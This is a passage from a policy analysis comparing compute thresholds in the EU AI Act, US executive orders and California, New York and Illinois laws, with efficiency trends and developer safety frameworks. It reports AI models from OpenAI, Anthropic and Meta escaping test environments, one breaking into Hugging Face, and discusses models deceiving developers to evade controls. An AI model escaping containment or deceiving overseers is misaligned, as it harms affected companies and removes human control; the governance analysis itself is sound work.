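The Act counts more compute toward its threshold than Heim and Koessler, who would count only the main training run. Its recital 111, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, includes pre-training, the generation of artificial training data and fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model. Suppose a developer's main run uses 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the later stages add another 20%, the top of the range that Ball and Ramakrishnan give. The total is 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, which passes the threshold of 10^25, although the main run alone would not.

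The guidelines treat a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* explains the indicative test, which is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a small fraction of that, so the test exempts thousands of small firms. It would also exempt somebody who used a little extra training to remove a model's safeguards, which is close to the risk described in Direction 28.

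#### Should the number go up or down?

The European Commission had not changed the 10^25 threshold when enforcement began, although Article 51 obliges it to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The consolidated law of 27 July 2026, shown on the Commission's *Article 51* page, still contains the figure. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

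Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. As the leading developers use more compute, a fixed threshold covers more models that are no longer near the front, so on this reading the Commission should raise it. Critch and Krueger were looking for the amount of compute with which a group could build something dangerous. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, which on their reading is a reason to lower the threshold. Recital 111, in the copy that Mishcon de Reya provides, lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for adjusting the threshold, but does not specify whether to raise or lower it.

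A threshold that follows the frontier keeps the number of regulated companies manageable. But if danger begins at some fixed level of ability, such a threshold will eventually leave models above that level unsupervised merely because better ones exist. The Commission could still designate those models individually under Annex XIII, which makes that route more important than it looks.

#### Enforcement since August 2026

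Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to take a model off the market, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

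Developers of models with systemic risk must also test their models, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The risks listed in the Commission's notice include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of control, which is the risk closest to the concern in ARCHES.

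The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. His firm represents AI developers in Europe, and he describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. The requests show that the Office is checking paperwork, but not that it has examined a model.

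The Office is also limited at first because developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they put on the market before August 2025 into compliance, and because it depends on companies to tell it what has happened. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

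### Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 came closer than any other rule to Direction 26, because it covered the ability to build models as well as the models themselves. Its reporting requirements relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. They applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" powerful models that the order called dual-use foundation models (Federal Register, 2023).

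These companies had to tell the federal government about current and planned training, how they protected the training process and the model weights, who possessed the weights, and how the models had performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Until the government issued guidance on testing, companies had to report the results of any tests on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model also mentioned models that could evade human control through deception. ARCHES lists replication and the manipulation of people among the routes to prepotence, and its term "unrecognized prepotence" covers a system that hides its abilities. The order thus included most of Critch and Krueger's worries, although it treated them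 as possible abilities for testers to look for and never mentioned extinction.

The order set two temporary thresholds for models, which the Secretary of Commerce could replace. The general threshold was 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Including integer operations prevented developers from avoiding the rule by changing the kind of arithmetic they used. The other threshold was 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as the letters of DNA. This is a thousandth of the general threshold, and low enough to cover a model from a university laboratory. The EU later chose the same figure for a very different purpose.

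The order's biological threshold combines compute with a second measure, as the better triggers for the hypothetical groups did, but the drafters did this only for biology.

The cluster rule required owners to report the location and total computing power of any cluster that exceeded 10^20 operations per second and had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that computing power takes about 100,000 H100s, so Fir, the hypothetical owner of 33,000, would not have had to report. An owner of 150,000 chips split evenly between two data centres would not have had to report either, because the definition had no provision against splitting like the one in the stormwater rules.

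The order also directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. This would have given the government a second source of information, since a cloud company knows how much computing it has sold and has less reason than its customer to understate it.

Order 14110 gave the government information but no power to stop a training run. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025, less than 15 months after President Biden signed it (Lewis Brisbois, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, 2026). The 10^26 threshold outlasted the order's requirements because state legislators had already begun to copy it.

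### Federal orders since the revocation

The next administration at first worked mainly to remove rules. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a December 2025 order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a light national law that would override state laws.

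The US government's position shifted after April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems. In June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order contains no compute threshold. It requires agencies to develop a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models, and the Director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". Agencies must also design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit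 for new models.

A test of ability indicates risk more directly than compute does, but it gives the government later warning. This test also covers only cyber abilities, so it would miss a model that was good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking.

Keeping the limit secret prevents two of the side effects that ARCHES predicted for a published one, because outsiders don't know what to acquire or what to stay just below. But a company cannot obey a rule if it cannot find out whether the rule applies to it, and the order avoids this problem only because nobody has to obey it.

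Commentators dispute whether the framework is voluntary in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that it is voluntary "in name only". The best evidence for this predates the completed framework. According to CSIS, the government used export controls on 12 June to block non-citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, reports that two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. OpenAI added that such a process should not become the long-term default.

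These episodes show that the government can delay a release without a licensing law, but not how it treats developers under the finished framework, which remains unpublished. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that it was still unclear which models the framework covers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework expressly does not restrict open models after their release, and that it relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Developers outside the United States have little reason to want that.

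### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. It covers developers who have trained, or started to train, a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material changes. Developers who, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, according to AlgeriaTech's *Three Laws, Three Philosophies*.

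SB 53 covers the risks of a company using its own models internally, which the EU rules mostly leave out. Large developers must consider these risks in their frameworks and send summaries of their assessments to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with $500 million in revenue and far below the European maximum.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws*, and uses the same 10^26 figure. Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS. Illinois passed SB 315 in mid-2026. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) describes it as based on the New York and California laws, with additional requirements.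 The main addition is mandatory third-party auditing from 2028, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups. OpenAI had opposed similar earlier efforts but endorsed this one.

Legislators found the audit the hardest part of Direction 26 to pass. CSIS reports that New York legislators removed an outside audit requirement from the first version of their bill after fierce opposition, and that California legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. Developers in California need only disclose whether they used outside evaluators. *Most States Are Regulating AI* mentions annual audits in its summary of New York's law, but if CSIS is right about the signed text, developers can conduct these themselves.

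California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed duties on companies that sell computing power as well as on developers, and would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS finds that the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan all lack the shutdown requirement. It concludes that moderate bills, close to what companies already did, became law while stricter ones failed. The laws that passed may therefore have changed behaviour little.

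### Comparison with Direction 26

The laws can be applied to the five hypothetical groups from the discussion of triggers. Suppose that each group trains a single model on all its chips, which are H100-class and run at 35% utilization, and sells the model in both Europe and California.

| Group | Chips | Days to 10^25 FLOP | Days to 10^26 FLOP | Which threshold covers it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash, a technology company | 50,000 | 7 | 66 | EU and California |
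| Birch, an exceptional start-up | 3,000 | 110 | 1,100 | EU only |
| Cedar, a weather service | 30,000 | 11 | 110 | Neither, because its model has one use |
| Elm, a university laboratory | 200 | 1,650 | 16,500 | Neither |
| Fir, which only rents out chips | 33,000 | 10 | 100 | Neither, until it trains a model |

The EU threshold classifies the first four groups correctly, covering the two that could build a dangerous system and leaving out the two that could not. The requirement that a model be general-purpose excludes Cedar without any judgment of Cedar's staff. Birch is only just covered. If its engineers stopped training after 100 days, their model would be just under the threshold, and the Commission would have to notice it and designate it. Birch stays below the Californian threshold for three years. The numbers for Birch are invented, but the difference in coverage follows from the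 tenfold gap between the thresholds.

Fir falls outside both because they apply to individual models. Of these rules, only Order 14110's cluster reporting requirement concerned what a group could build, and none of the laws compared here has replaced it. The states' revenue test applies to companies, but it measures sales. Sales are a poor guide to whether a company could build a prepotent system, since a well-funded laboratory with no product might have no revenue.

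Together, the laws use all three measures that ARCHES suggested. Processing power became the main trigger, Annex XIII adds the quality and size of the data set, and Order 14110 used network bandwidth to define a cluster. ARCHES meant the thresholds to come from an estimate of the resources necessary or sufficient for a prepotent system, but none of the legal figures rests on one. The EU's 10^25 reflects the technology of 2023, and the American 10^26 was a provisional number that the Secretary of Commerce could update.

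The duties overlap in part with the registration and audits of Direction 26. Notification to the Commission works much like registration, as did the reports under Order 14110. California requires developers to publish a safety framework, which goes further than registration because the public can read it, but the state does not have to approve it. The closest equivalents to audits are the AI Office's power to evaluate a model and the Illinois requirement that starts in 2028. The AI Act does not oblige developers to hire outside evaluators.

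Direction 26 does not specify who should do the checking, so the laws add to the proposal rather than depart from it. The EU has a regulator that can demand access and impose fines. The NSA can assess abilities with secret tests, but only when a developer cooperates or gives in to pressure. California relies mostly on developers' own statements and on whistleblowers, whom SB 53 protects.

ARCHES also expressed hope for worldwide limits, and this is where the laws fall furthest short. The AI Act has the longest reach. Its Article 2, as quoted in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, covers developers, wherever they are established, who place general-purpose models on the EU market. A company that keeps its model to itself generally does not have to comply, and Direction 26 was mainly about systems that would otherwise stay private. SB 53 does cover internal use, but only by developers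 within the reach of Californian law. No law in force requires a laboratory that avoids both markets to tell anyone outside its own country what it is building.

### The four classes of activity

The laws fit into the four classes of computing activity in ARCHES, though not always neatly.

| Class in ARCHES | Closest rules | How well they fit |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously safe | Training below 10^23 FLOP in the EU and below 10^26 in California | Loosely: the laws exempt these models without finding them safe |
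| Developer's own precautions | SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the EU's duties above 10^23 | Well for the states; the EU's duties here concern documents more than safety |
| Third-party regulator | EU duties above 10^25; Illinois audits from 2028 | Well for the EU; Illinois uses private auditors |
| Forbidden to everyone | None based on compute | No rule |

Order 14110 fell between leaving precautions to developers and regulating them from outside. Under the order, the government received test results but had no power to respond to bad ones. Order 14409 is harder to classify. Its text leaves precautions to developers and offers government help on request. If the NSA's judgment in practice decides when a company can release a model, the order is a form of outside regulation. Only people who have seen the framework can say whether it does.

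ARCHES assumed a single set of classes for everyone, but Europe and California can now classify the same model differently. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is overseen by a regulator in Europe, while California's SB 53 treats it like any model too small to need precautions.

European law forbids some uses of AI outright, including harmful manipulation and unfair scoring of people. These bans depend on how a system is used and apply to systems of any size. The AI Office's power to take a model off the market is closer to what ARCHES meant, but it applies to one model at a time and does not prohibit building similar ones.

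Bans on training above a compute limit exist only in proposals. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would start at a tenth of the compute at which the EU now presumes systemic risk.

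## Models that a compute threshold misses

A compute threshold works if the powerful models are above it and most other models are below it. Checking this requires knowing how much compute each model took, which most leading developers keep secret. Outsiders rely largely on estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models.

### Counting the models above each threshold

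By June 2025 Epoch had identified more than 30 models that it believed were trained with over 10^25 FLOP. Very few of these, including xAI's Grok 3, had passed 10^26. The first model above 10^25 was OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, and developers announced about two more a month during 2024. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. They give each range a 90% chance of containing the true number.

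Epoch can estimate a model's compute well when the developer publishes enough detail. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, allows two separate calculations. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At 35% utilization, that comes to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The other calculation needs no information about chips:

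training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of tokens

For each token, which is a word or part of a word, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out the correction. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The two results are within 10% of each other.

Developers of closed models usually publish none of these numbers. Epoch then relies on indirect evidence, such as the size of the company's cluster, and for some models it infers compute from test scores. A model that scores as well as others that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP gets a similar estimate. Estimates based on scores are reasonable for filling gaps in a database, but they are a poor test of thresholds because they assume the connection between compute and ability that the test is meant to check. If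 an efficient developer trained a model below the threshold that scored as well as models above it, the estimate would wrongly place it above the threshold.

### The same ability from less compute

Developers keep finding ways to train a model to the same performance with less compute, by improving the network's design, the training method or the data. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, most of them at Epoch, compared how much compute language models from 2012 to 2023 had needed to reach a given accuracy at predicting text. The compute needed halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Epoch usually rounds this to a threefold reduction each year.

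At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. The uncertainty in the rate matters a lot over longer periods. The last column of the table starts in October 2023, when Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 figure.

| Time for the compute needed to halve | Fall per year | Starting from 10^26, needed after two years | Needed in December 2026 for what would have taken 10^26 in October 2023 |
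|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 3.6 × 10^24 | 5.9 × 10^23 |

On the central estimate, a model with the ability that the order's drafters associated with 10^26 can now be trained with about a twenty-fifth of that compute, which is below even the European threshold of 10^25. At the slow end of the range, such a model would still take just over 10^25, so the European threshold would cover it.

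These rates are averages. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which is only loosely connected with dangerous abilities. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most of the gain came from the switch to the transformer, a network design whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. Progress for small models was far slower, so a laboratory training at 10^23 FLOP may not get three times more from the same compute every year.

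Individual models also differ in efficiency by much more than the trend suggests. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months later, used about an eleventh as much compute, and matched or beat the Meta model on most of the tests in DeepSeek's technical report. Five months of threefold annual progress would explain a factor of only 1.6. The rest comes from differences between the two teams and their choices. Meta's model exceeds the European threshold for presuming systemic risk and DeepSeek's does not, though the Commission could still designate DeepSeek's model.

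### Reinforcement learning and compute at the time of use

Developers used to use nearly all of a model's training compute for pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. They now use much more for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, the company reported using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

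California's threshold accounts for this change. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* quotes the statutory definition, which also includes compute used for reinforcement learning. A model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and the same amount of reinforcement learning is therefore above 10^26. The change affects outside estimates more, because the formula based on parameters and tokens covers only pre-training.

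Reinforcement learning can also make a smaller model better than a larger one. Epoch judged in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier. OpenAI seems to have found extensive further training of a smaller model more worthwhile than scaling up pre-training again.

No threshold for models counts the compute used to run them. A model can reason for longer before answering, or make many attempts at a problem and keep the best. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) described techniques that let a developer cut training compute roughly tenfold by using much more compute each time the model runs. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and run with a lot of compute might therefore match one trained with 10^26 FLOP and run with little.

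Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that rapid growth in inference compute would derail governance by training thresholds. That seems right if the extra compute goes into running finished models. If developers use it during training instead, for example to generate better training data, a broad enough definition of training compute could still count it. Direction 26 would have had less of this problem, since a group's processing power includes the machines it uses to run its models.

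### Anthropic's disclosure

The best evidence on how well the 10^26 threshold works came from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who stated on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He said that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that a few had taken considerably less compute. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, also reports that McCandlish thought outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude.

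McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He expects AI systems to do a growing share of algorithm research, so progress could speed up even if training runs grow little. He still considers compute essential to AI development, but thinks regulators should also consider what a model can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

The disclosure suggests that some of the models outsiders list as above 10^26 probably don't belong there. And if Anthropic counts compute as California does, most of its 2026 models were not "frontier models" under SB 53. Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, since one large model is enough, so it would still have to publish a safety framework. But the duty to publish a transparency report before release, as the National Law Review describes it, applies to new or substantially modified frontier models, so SB 53 would not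 have required one for some of the most capable models in the world.

A criterion of the kind that Critch and Krueger proposed would have covered these models. Direction 26 is about what a group could build, and Anthropic has a lot of computing power, whatever share of it goes into any single training run. Whether a rule applies to a company's total computing power or to a single training run matters more here than where it sets the threshold. A regulator who asked how much computing power a company controls would have put Anthropic on the list years ago, without needing to know anything about its algorithms.

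The disclosure is also relevant to the hypothetical start-up Birch, whose exceptional team needed far fewer chips than a competent one. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he acknowledges that Anthropic cannot see their data. Unlike Birch, Anthropic is not short of chips. But if a rich company can reach the frontier below the threshold, a poorer one with equally good people may eventually do so too.

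### The Hugging Face incident

Two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. By 22 July 2026 the break-in had prompted calls for regulation and for other ways of testing frontier models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment*). Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that some of their models had also escaped from testing. None of these events triggered a duty under SB 53, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026).

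Accounts differ on why the law did not apply. McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold. OpenAI asked California to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation, which suggests the problem was the stage of development. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the hack did not meet the law's "reporting threshold", which could mean a threshold for compute or for the seriousness of the event.

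A developer must report an incident only if both the model and the event meet the statute's conditions. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the duty covers incidents involving a developer's frontier models, and the state merely encourages reports about smaller ones. The event must also be a "critical safety incident". A loss of control qualifies if it results in death or bodily injury, so a break-in at a software platform, which injures nobody, would not qualify on that ground. The term also covers harm from a catastrophe and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

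The definition of an incident was therefore enough to exclude the Hugging Face case, however much compute the models took. The compute threshold may also have excluded it, but that depends on figures that OpenAI has not disclosed and that McCandlish had no direct way of knowing. If the event fitted none of the four kinds of incident, each possible amendment would have the following effect.

| Change to SB 53 | If the models took more than 10^26 FLOP | If they took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP |
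|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold to 10^25 | Still not reportable | Still not reportable |
| Widen the definition of an incident | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Do both | Reportable | Reportable |

In *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked officials to consider widening the definition of critical safety incidents to include a range of cases in which developers lose control, specifically including the recently reported ones. The order did not ask for a lower compute threshold.

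The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the resulting recommendations, which appeared on 18 November. The review proposes more incident reporting, state power to order an emergency shutdown, and limits on AI that designs its own successors. It would also require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, which addresses OpenAI's point about stages. The state would also set baseline standards for all AI companies, which could make the threshold matter less.

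In a separate review of the threshold, the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the rule will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on the first two criteria but badly on the third as long as companies keep their figures secret. McCandlish's statement corrected a mistake that outsiders had no good way to find. The department stopped accepting public comments at the end of May 2026, before the Hugging Face incident and long before Anthropic's disclosure.

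Herbosch (2026) explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the incident would have been reportable in Europe, but warns that future incidents may not be. Such reports are particularly important for SB 53, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes as a way of gathering evidence about AI risks for later policy. A law with that purpose should at least require a developer to report when its models break out and attack another company.

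### Would anyone see developers gathering below a threshold?

Critch and Krueger warned that groups might acquire slightly less capacity than a published limit, much as drivers settle near a speed limit. Economists call this behaviour bunching. To detect it, they plot how many people or firms are at each level of the regulated quantity, draw the smooth curve they would expect without the rule, and look for an excess of cases just below the threshold and a shortage just above it. In France, for example, many labour regulations begin at 50 employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found an unusually large number of firms with 49.

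The same plot for AI models would show a cluster a little under 10^26 FLOP and a gap above it, but outsiders could not see such a cluster with the data they have. Suppose that 60 models are evenly spread, on a logarithmic scale, between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. About three would be between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26. If five more developers deliberately stopped in that band, it would contain eight models, which would look suspicious. But if Epoch's estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the estimates for the extra five would be scattered from about 2 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^26, and on average fewer than one would remain in the band.

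There is no public evidence that developers' training runs cluster just below either threshold. Efficiency explains Anthropic's disclosure much better than avoidance does. Some of its models took far less than 10^26 FLOP, whereas a company avoiding the rule would presumably use all the compute it could up to the limit. Anthropic has also asked for a lower threshold that would cover more of its own models. It would gain little by keeping one model small, because SB 53's framework duty applies to the company rather than to each model.

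The incentive to stay below a threshold could be stronger in other cases. A developer that has never trained a frontier model can avoid the Californian law by staying below 10^26, although a company with little revenue would be exempt from the heaviest duties anyway. Crossing the European threshold of 10^25 brings more duties at once, including risk assessment and incident reporting, so a company approaching it has more reason to stay below it.

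Better data could distinguish deliberate gathering below a threshold from gains in efficiency, because those gains don't depend on the number in the law. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25 and models began to cluster just below it, avoidance would be the obvious explanation. A developer's accounts might also show that it left compute-intensive steps, such as generating training data, out of its total to stay under the limit. The European AI Office is in the best position to check, because developers of general-purpose models must record their training compute from 10^23 FLOP upwards and the Office can request these records for models on both sides of 10^25.

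It matters little for safety why a capable model falls below the threshold. The safety margin that ARCHES called for helps both when developers gather just below the threshold and when efficiency gains let them train capable models with less compute. Developers who gather there don't shrink the margin further, but efficiency gains shrink it every year. A legislature could stop avoidance with one well-drafted rule on how to count compute, but it would have to keep revising the threshold as efficiency improves.

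### Is a crude filter good enough?

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against these thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She called them "shortsighted" as governments had implemented them and thought they would probably fail to reduce risk. Her main evidence was that smaller models often beat larger ones. For instance, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters easily outperformed the previous year's Falcon model, which had 180 billion.

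Hooker also argued that scaling laws predict pre-training error rather than the abilities regulators care about, and that developers can improve a model in ways that training compute does not reflect. No deployed model had reached the American threshold at the time, so she concluded that the rule rested on a belief about future models and did nothing about the harm that existing ones might cause. If governments insisted on using compute, she wanted them to adjust the threshold as the distribution of models changed and to combine it with other measures in a risk index.

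Heim and Koessler accepted most of these facts, but they wanted compute only as a first filter. A first filter can raise many false alarms and still be useful, because a closer look will clear a harmless model with modest effort. Hooker's point that some big models turn out to be weak is therefore a minor objection. In 2024 it was also reasonable to think that the most dangerous models would be among the largest.

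Missed models are more damaging to the defence, since nobody examines a model more closely if the filter never selects it. The argument for a crude filter therefore depends on setting it near the compute needed for a dangerous model, as the 2,000-chip trigger did for the hypothetical groups. After McCandlish's statement, 10^26 no longer meets that condition. So Hooker was right about this threshold, but Heim and Koessler's general idea still holds if legislators lower the number or add another way to cover models, such as the Commission's power to designate them.

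Moving thresholds, including Hooker's proposal, can miss models from developers who have learned to train with less compute. Kumar and Manning considered a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which is convenient for a regulator. But if the largest run took 10^27 FLOP, the rule would start at 10^26 and miss most of the 2026 Claude models.

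### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026, it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers' models. McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most other companies and that he considered this reasonable.

On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized a proposed 10^25 FLOP threshold. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that it is about a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP of leading models, so it could impose rules for advanced AI on small firms and independent developers. He said rich laboratories would easily absorb the costs and gain an advantage.

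The concern about costs is serious. Renting the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, but a fixed compliance bill would be a much larger share of its budget than of Anthropic's. The comparison with 10^27 is weaker. McCandlish's disclosure, four days after Sacks spoke, means that some frontier models are less than ten times above the proposed threshold. A model's distance from the largest training run is not a good measure of how far behind it is.

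A revenue test would meet most of Sacks's objection. Anthropic's recommendation concerns large developers, and California already applies a revenue test to its heaviest duties. With such a test, a lower threshold would mostly bring in more models from companies that the law already covers. Protecting small companies this way would also leave out a small company with an exceptional team.

The new threshold would not last long either. The compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in a little over two years on the central estimate of efficiency gains, almost four years on the slow estimate, and about 17 months on the fast one. A legislature that moved the threshold to 10^25 in 2027 might have the same argument again before the end of the decade.

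Anthropic's position on thresholds is stricter than its position on what the government may do about a model above them. In October *Politico* published a confidential draft of a federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model's release or use only if it convinced a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash*).

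Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, check the models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. Safety advocates preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, to the draft. They objected that the draft would let evaluators certify themselves, which might lead evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks, and that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

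The draft would also override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic admitted that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The wording matters for cases like Hugging Face because the original text, if Congress passed it, could displace California's reporting rules just as the state was preparing to widen them. And if a model escaped and broke into another company's systems, the government could not block it without also showing that damage on that enormous scale was imminent.

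## Capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Lawmakers mostly based their first thresholds on the compute used to train a model, while the leading developers based theirs on what a model can do. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, a month before Order 14110. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with similar policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia.

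These policies, usually called safety frameworks, are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop.

### How a threshold works

A developer has to describe a dangerous ability before any of its models has it. One threshold in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

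Testers cannot let volunteers build a weapon to see how much a model helps, so they test parts of the task. The Frontier Model Forum describes a trial in which novices work through a simulation of the core steps, some with the model and some without it. The difference in their success rates, known as uplift, is an estimate of how much the model helps.

Such tests are better at ruling an ability out than at confirming it. A model that cannot help with an easy part of the job cannot help with the whole job, but one that does well on the easy part may still be harmless. Developers therefore ask whether they can rule the ability out. The rule Anthropic used in 2025 required stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if Anthropic had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it.

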